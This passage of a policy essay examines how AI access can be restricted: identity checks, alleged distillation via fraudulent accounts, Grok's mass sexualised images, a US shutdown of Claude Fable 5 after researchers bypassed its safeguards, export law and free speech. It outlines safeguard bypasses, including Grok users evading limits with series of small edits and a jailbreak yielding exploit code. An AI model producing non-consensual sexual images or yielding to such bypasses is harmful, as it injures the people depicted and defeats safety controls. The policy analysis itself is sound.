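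Neither company's explanation mentions an incident or a count of misuse that prompted the checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* connects Anthropic's checks with growing abuse by cybercriminals and with new regulation. The research firm's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that OpenAI wanted to block developers from certain countries and tie each developer to one organisation. These are an analyst's inferences, but they show that one check can serve many purposes. OpenAI also requires business verification from advertisers, who may never use a powerful model.

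### 24,000 accounts used for copying

Providers also want to stop competitors from copying their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the answers. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic's allegation.

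| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and the use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming and computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

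Anthropic traced the campaigns without checking identity documents. It compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies, and it linked some accounts in the DeepSeek campaign to individual researchers. Accounts in that campaign also shared payment methods. Even weak identification can therefore help investigators connect many accounts, although it did not stop anyone from opening these.

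In response, Anthropic tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Security research programmes exist to give trusted people access, so some untrustworthy people had evidently passed the vetting.

Copying a model overlaps only partly with dangerous misuse. Anthropic argues that a copied model will probably lack the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if the copy's developer publishes its weights. But a request to analyse a spreadsheet can help someone copy a model and be otherwise harmless. If an agency ended anonymous access once a provider found 20,000 fraudulent accounts, it could be responding to commercial copying, even if none of those accounts had been used to help commit a crime.

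Identity checks affect resellers and fraudsters differently. Suppose a verified account costs $50 on the black market. A reseller that needs 20,000 accounts would have to spend $1 million, and the same again after a wave of bans. A fraudster who needs one account would spend $50. Introducing checks could therefore greatly reduce copying but hardly change serious crime.

### How X restricted Grok's image tools

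X's restriction of Grok in January 2026 is a clearer case of a company narrowing access because of publicly visible misuse. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. When users asked Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph, it posted the result for anyone to view.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times report, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

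They used two AI models to find sexualised images of women among 525,000 of the posts, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's results. A third group, AI Forensics, studied an earlier, partly overlapping period, as Computer Weekly reported.

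| Researchers | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% | – |

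The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included people in swimwear, so some of its three million images may show adults who asked for a picture of themselves. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it scaled up to an estimate of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be a great deal of harm in eleven days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the estimate as a minimum, describing it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

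X's first step, on 8 January, was to let only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reported that most X users could no longer make images with Grok, but CNN (2026) found that anyone could still use an "edit image" button on X and that the tools remained free on Grok's website and app.

Conger and colleagues say the payment rule significantly reduced the number of images that Grok posted. But some users may have moved to the free tools, where nobody outside the company could count what they made. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, conceded that payment might slightly reduce the volume and make users easier to trace. But it objected that X would profit from the abuse, and that tracing offers little comfort when so few cases end in conviction.

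On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Two days later X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that this also applied to paying subscribers. X had earlier limited who could use the tool, and was now limiting what it would do. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. A week later, Grok no longer fulfilled most requests for bikinis, but it still edited images to show women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its app and website still generated sexual images in private.

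### What continued after the restrictions

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured the abuse that remained after both restrictions. They analysed 50,041 public conversations, collected between 19 February and 27 March, in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as likely abuse. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of all the conversations analysed, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

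These figures don't show that abuse fell from 65% of images to 3%, because Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, a much narrower category than sexualised images, and had no data from before the restrictions. They found that abuse continued on most days of the period. Many users got round the safeguards with a series of small edits to clothing, pose or background, each of which could look harmless alone.

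The abuse was also concentrated, with the nine most active of the 839 users accounting for 20.3% of the 1,526 cases, or about 34 each in just over five weeks. If X was enforcing its own rule, these nine were paying subscribers, so the company had payment details for people who repeatedly broke its rules in public. It could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases by closing their accounts early. Identifying users does little good if the company does not act on the information. Vergnolle notes that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

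IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, but did not date the tests.

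Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the case as open, with no finding on whether X broke the law. The European Commission's investigation of X was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok.

An EU-wide ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Like X's second restriction, the ban depends on what a system will produce, regardless of whether its users have given their names.

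X's response resembles a misuse trigger without a threshold. The company acted under public pressure, after nine days and more than four million images, and it never announced how much abuse would make it act. It could act because it hosted the model, and the misuse was unusually easy to see because Grok posted its images in public.

### Privacy, leaks and exclusion

An identity check creates a record that lets the provider connect a person's legal name to everything they have typed, which may include questions about an illness, a marriage or a crime committed by an employer. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are and not to train models on it, but it will disclose the data when valid legal process requires it. A patient may decide not to ask about an illness. A dissident has to consider which government might demand the data, and a journalist has to consider whether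 a court could use the record to find a source.

The images can also leak. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. Users can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Persona also appears to handle OpenAI's checks, according to a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, so one break-in could expose customers of two of the largest AI companies.

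Companies can change their promises about such data. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's page, Persona could use the data to improve its own fraud prevention. The later version drops that wording but allows several unnamed "fraud prevention partners" to use the data for verification and fraud prevention, which may permit much the same thing.

Other people cannot pass the check. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject photocopies and expired documents, so someone whose passport has lapsed, or who fled a country without one, may have no acceptable document. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports, and a developer started the forum thread because they could not find out whether Russian passports qualified. In *Organization could not be verified*, another thread there, a user with valid identification describes being locked out after two attempts. OpenAI's staff cannot manually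 override a result. Anthropic allows several attempts and lets users ask for a review.

The number of people a check excludes depends largely on how widely a provider applies it. Suppose a check stops 60% of misusers and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. The table compares a service that checks all its users with one that checks only those who want advanced hacking tools.

| | Check on every user | Check on users of hacking tools |
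|---|---|---|
| People checked | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Misusers among them | 1,000 | 500 |
| Misusers stopped | 600 | 300 |
| Legitimate users refused | 99,990 | 1,995 |
| Legitimate users refused for each misuser stopped | About 167 | About 7 |

The universal check stops twice as many misusers as the narrow check but refuses about 50 times as many legitimate users. This favours narrow checks on particular capabilities, which is roughly how OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced them. The narrow check fails if misusers can do the same damage with the tools that remain open to everyone.

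### Proving a fact without giving a name

Often a provider needs to know only one fact about a user, such as whether they are an adult or have already been banned. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes how a user whom Anthropic suspects of being under 18 can prove otherwise through Yoti, a separate company. Anthropic needs to learn only whether the user is old enough, though Yoti still sees whatever evidence the user provides.

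Cryptography can separate the two sides more completely. With a blind signature, for example, an issuer such as a passport office approves a digital token without seeing it. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that if you raise a number smaller than N to the power d, raise the result to the power e, and divide by N, the remainder is the original number.

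The user picks a random serial number, x, and hides it with another random number, r, by sending the issuer x·r^e. The issuer checks the user's passport and raises what it received to the power d:

(x·r^e)^d = x^d·r.

The user divides by r to get x^d, which is the issuer's signature on x, and shows x and x^d to the AI provider. The provider raises x^d to the power e. If the result is x, the provider knows that the issuer approved this user, but it does not learn the user's name. The issuer never saw x, so it could not identify the user even if the provider showed it the token.

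If the issuer gives each person one token a year, a provider can ban a token and keep its owner out until the next year. This would preserve much of the value of a ban while keeping a dissident's name private. But police could not use the token to trace someone who planned an attack, and people could sell their tokens with less fear of being caught. The token also would not show that a user works in a laboratory unless an issuer certified that too. The user's payment card, internet address or conversations might still reveal who they are.

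A digital identity document can be designed to confirm a person's age without showing the name and address printed on a plastic card. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital identity documents, which makes this kind of check harder to adopt.

### Whether identity checks reduce misuse

None of the evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic or X shows that misuse fell after identity checks began. OpenAI and Anthropic give no before-and-after figures in their descriptions of the checks. The research on Grok comes closest, but it concerns a payment rule and has no earlier period for comparison. Anthropic's account bans rose nearly eightfold in the half-year when its checks began, but bans are a poor measure of misuse.

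A provider could test the check better by introducing it for one capability at a time and comparing confirmed misuse of that capability with misuse of similar ones that remained unchecked. It would need to keep the number of investigators and their methods the same. The provider would also need to look for people who had moved to its other tools or to other companies, because their departure would make the check look more effective than it was.

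Ending anonymous access to hosted models could have only a limited effect, because people who refuse to show identification can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. People who make sexual deepfakes already have thousands of downloadable model variants and many dedicated websites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular such sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. Fontana and colleagues cite research that found a new US regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make these images.

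Grok added many sexualised images even though substitutes existed. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos, while Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in nine days. As Fontana and colleagues explain, someone who wanted such an image used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture and post it somewhere. On X, a single public reply did all of this. Restricting a convenient hosted tool can therefore prevent abuse by people who would not take the trouble to set up their own model.

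A determined hacker who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro has little reason to show identification for a hosted model of similar ability, such as Claude Mythos 5. An identity check on a hosted model is most useful against such users in the months before an open-weight model matches its ability.

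## Government powers to block or withdraw a model

A company can choose how much to find out about its users. In June 2026 the US government ordered one company to stop serving people it had no way to identify, and two of the most capable hosted models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's classifiers block dangerous hacking requests and, as a deliberate safety margin, many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards will usually reach only requests within that margin.

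Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration says that Amazon raised the problem and that Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He did threaten criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over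 AI Models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had described the bypass to the company only orally.

Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Checking passports would not have solved the problem, because lawful permanent residents may hold foreign passports but do not count as foreign under the rules. Many requests also arrive through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company could breach the controls if its sales or coding tools passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

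Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

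By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and computing power for research.

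### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight K2 series. If these results are correct, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as well short of cutting-edge.

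CyberScoop reports that officials feared more jailbreaks would soon follow. That was a better argument than the bypass itself, because Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and a minor bypass can be a sign that a more serious one is possible. However, outside testers and government agencies had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

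Lutnick gave no reasons for the order, so people guessed at them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some saw it as punishment. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. An announced threshold would have given people something to check these suspicions against, though it would not have ended them.

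### The order as a conditional restriction

The order came after the evidence about Fable 5's safeguards changed between 9 and 12 June. Neither observed misuse nor a newly discovered capability triggered it. Anthropic knew of no harm from any jailbreak reported to it, and the government had helped test the safeguards before the model's release.

| Part of a conditional rule | The order of 12 June |
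|---|---|
| Indicator | A reported way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| Threshold | None announced |
| Observation period | None announced; the order came three days after release |
| Decision-maker | The commerce secretary |
| Response | A licence for access by any foreign national |
| Condition for lifting | None in the letter, which applied "until further notice" |

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for most of this missing information. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law on emerging technologies requires.

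Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a scoring system that could serve as a threshold. They would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion is marginal risk, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score low on it. A government could announce in advance which scores would lead to a pause, but it should not leave the scoring to the companies whose models could be paused.

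A trigger based on weak safeguards makes sense only for hosted models. Anthropic could fix Fable 5 within weeks and give every user the fixed version. A capable open-weight model would fail the same standard on the day of its release, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and its developer could not comply afterwards. The June order therefore had the greatest effect on the kind of model that its developer can fix.

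*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. The reversal does not prove this, because the department attributed it to Anthropic's new safeguards. Still, the availability of substitutes is a good reason to doubt that the shutdown made anyone safer.

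### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in specified countries, such as Russia and China.

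Under US rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not the same as receiving it.

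The department could reply that a competitor can use a model's answers to train a copy. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the rules already deal with a similar case. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet handing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the question may remain undecided.

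Export law suits a model's weights much better than its answers, because whoever receives the weights has the technology itself. But the export rules exempt published software, so a developer can avoid them by making its weights public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how the Biden administration imposed an export control on the weights of some closed models in January 2025 but kept the exemption for public ones. The Trump administration rescinded the control in May 2025, before it could be used for a case like Fable 5.

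A letter like Lutnick's might apply to an American developer that has not yet published its weights, because the exemption would not yet be in effect. It is unsettled whether the department could use a licence to prevent the publication that would create the exemption. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have worked far worse than controls on physical goods.

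### What a government can reach after publication

In a September 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Few chokepoints remain once the weights are public, and export law covers only some of them.

| Point of control | What a government could do there | What stays out of reach |
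|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Require tests, or delay or forbid publication | Developers in other countries |
| Model-sharing sites | Order the removal of files | Copies that people already have |
| Cloud companies | Forbid them to run a model, or make them check customers | Users with their own hardware, and foreign clouds |
| Public procurement | Refuse products that contain the model | Private buyers and criminals |
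| Export law | Require licences for weights that are still private | Published weights |

Cloud companies matter more as models grow, because most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a company that governments can identify and regulate. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary that opposes export controls, also recommends that policymakers look to the firms that provide access to models. These firms can monitor for abuse and close abusers' accounts, which is milder than banning a model because legitimate customers can keep using it.

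A licence requirement for downloads would be harsher. An article in Just Security argues that such a requirement would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access and do little to reduce misuse inside the United States.

Officials have also considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listing a laboratory probably would not stop Americans from downloading its published weights, because the list restricts what Americans may send to a company, and a user can download a file without sending the company anything. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, and people could still download its GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, says instead that listing the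 laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October 2026, the government had not listed further open-weight developers over the copying of American models.

### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, argued for using more of these powers against Chinese models. Their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American carriers kept buying the equipment after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think models will be harder to remove because people adapt them, rename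 them and build them into other products.

US lawmakers examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of these models could take six months. Airbnb and DoorDash run the models without paying their Chinese developers, so a government that tracked payments would learn little about how widely Americans use them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

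The report makes 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also fund an American open-weight programme and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This list would help a government find a model it had decided to restrict, if suppliers know which models their own suppliers used.

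The chairs describe actual misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and they call the case an early warning. They also put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars in computing. But the proposed bars depend on where a model comes from, so they would not apply to an equally dangerous American model. They also would not stop criminals like the bank attacker, who do not need federal contracts.

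Treasury and White House officials have discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a republished Reuters story. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan would go ahead.

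### Why MacCarthy would include open weights in the US review

MacCarthy attributes the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the government's voluntary review partly to a campaign against possible restrictions on Chinese open models, led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far by sparing them from safety review as well. MacCarthy also considers the programme voluntary in name only, because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused to cooperate. The Fable 5 order makes that threat believable.

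One objection to reviewing open models is that users can remove any safeguards the review requires. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or further training, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. The comparison is weak because a provider can monitor or refuse further training on its own servers but not on a user's. A better answer is that a review could rely on worst-case tests, which do not assume the safeguards will survive.

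MacCarthy accepts that a review is effective only if the government can ban models that fail it. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while criminals abroad still downloaded the files. MacCarthy answers that opponents of gun control make much the same argument, yet many countries have banned guns and become safer. Most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary users would find it unattractive there.

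This answer is convincing for casual misusers and for models that need a data centre. It is less convincing for a skilled group with a smaller model because, unlike a gun, one copy of a file can supply any number of people. MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and servers are the real gap, and hopes that the United States and China will cooperate on narrow, technical risks, as they already do against online scam centres. On this view, the United States would have more to bargain with if every developer had to pass its review before entering the American market.

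### European powers to withdraw or recall a model

The European Union has a clearer written power than the one Lutnick used. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can first demand documents and evaluate the model, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientific experts. It can also open a formal dialogue with the provider and, if the model poses a systemic risk, close the case by accepting binding commitments to reduce that risk. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

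A company would therefore know who decides and how the case might end, which Anthropic did not know on 12 June. The Commission receives reports of serious incidents from developers of the most capable models, so it has both the information and the authority that a misuse trigger needs. The Act has no rule connecting the two, such as a number of incidents that leads to a withdrawal.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of the technical documentation that others must prepare, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Models that pose a systemic risk do not get the exemption. To qualify, a model must also have a licence that lets people use, modify and share it freely. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that places extra conditions on large users does not meet this requirement. GLM-5.3 probably does not qualify, because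 Z.AI requires a security review of very large companies that sell access to it.

Withdrawal can be as complete for a hosted model as the shutdown of Fable 5 was, but for an open-weight model it would affect only the provider's own files and later versions. The Commission might also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or assets in Europe.

### China's undecided policy

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government is often the one best placed to stop a release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It did not stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable.

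In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. He also asked for stronger risk awareness and for AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and possibly customers for their cloud services. They also undercut expensive American rivals while the United States restricts China's supply of chips.

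Webster thinks officials are unlikely to change their minds over dissidents using open models to organise against the Communist Party. China already checks identities and monitors communication on the platforms that reach large numbers of people. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more plausible trigger. If a Chinese model helped someone break into Chinese banks, Beijing might restrict the next release, which would amount to a misuse trigger with no announced threshold. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits could take the best open-weight models off the market without any American action, though for commercial or strategic reasons as much as for safety.

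### Free speech and published weights

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) made this argument to NTIA when the agency was deciding whether to recommend restrictions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If weights are like source code in this respect, a ban on publishing them restricts speech.

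Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on two other principles: Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and developers make expressive choices, much as editors do, when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and limits speech no more than necessary.

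The main reply is that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Salib (2024) makes a related argument that a model's answers are not the speech of its developer or its user, because the model can produce almost any opinion, including ones that neither holds. Salib still expects some protection, because a government that regulates tools for speaking burdens speech indirectly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also does not claim that weights fall entirely outside the First Amendment.

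Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most downloads, since a shop that installs a chatbot has no interest in reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights. It fits less well for researchers who study weights to learn how models work, because the numbers are the information they need. A court might want a rule to accommodate their research.

The procedure for restricting a release could raise legal problems even if weights are not speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they class a restriction on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint, a rule that requires an official's permission before publication. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and submit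 to prompt judicial review. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

A conditional restriction would be easier to defend in court if it had a clear threshold, a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal. A letter like Lutnick's, with no reasons and no end date, would be much harder to defend if it stopped someone from publishing. Confirmed attacks would make the danger easier to prove than test results alone, but the government would also have to show that holding back the next model would prevent harm.

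## Whom a restriction stops and what it costs

Withholding a model stops only attackers who lack a substitute, and it also delays defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, weighs both effects in one formula.

### Who would get the capability anyway

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a model's weights, train a copy of a hosted model on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few of these options and grow in number when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many people and organisations that look after software, often with little money.

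Suppose a developer withholds its model. The chance that someone has found an adequate substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt),

where 1/λ is the average wait in years for that person's group. Publishing the weights raises the chance to 1, so the capability that publication adds is

q·e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). The table applies the formula to this example and to two others from the same work.

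| Situation after one year | Attackers' chance of a substitute | Defenders' chance of a substitute | Publication adds for attackers | Publication adds for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 61% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 18% | 78% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find them faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 86% | 39% | 0.68 | 0.61 |

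In the main example, publishing the model helps defenders slightly more than attackers, because attackers were more likely to manage without it. But opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly all of the model's usefulness in every case.

### How access becomes harm or protection

Harm depends on the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do:

Δ = Δ₀ + q_S·X_S − (q_D + ηn)·X_D.

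Δ₀ is the gap at the start. X_S is 0 until the attackers have the capability and 1 afterwards, and X_D works the same way for defenders. The term ηn is the extra protection from having many independent defenders, where n is how widely they have access and η is how much that access contributes. Harm grows faster than the gap, so a big lead for attackers does disproportionate damage.

Commey assumes that controlled (hosted or vetted) access reaches 18% as many defenders as open weights do. Once both sides have the capability, the gap between attackers and defenders is 0.10 under controlled access and about −0.16 with open weights, where the negative value means defenders are ahead. The open-weights figure includes a 13% slowdown in defenders' work caused by safeguards. The result depends on η, which measures how much extra defenders contribute. If they contributed nothing, the gap would be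 0.20 under controlled access and 0.32 with open weights, so publishing the weights would increase attackers' advantage.

The formula for society's welfare adds the remaining effects:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt)·[b − h(Δ) − m] dt − I.

Here b is the yearly benefit of access, h(Δ) is the harm from the gap, m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, and I is a one-time loss, which for published weights reflects that nobody can recall them. The discount rate ρ makes later years count less.

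Withholding has the greatest advantage over publication when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. The advantage shrinks as those attackers find substitutes faster, but if m or I is large enough, withholding remains better however fast they are.

If sophisticated attackers already have a substitute, publication with safeguards is better when

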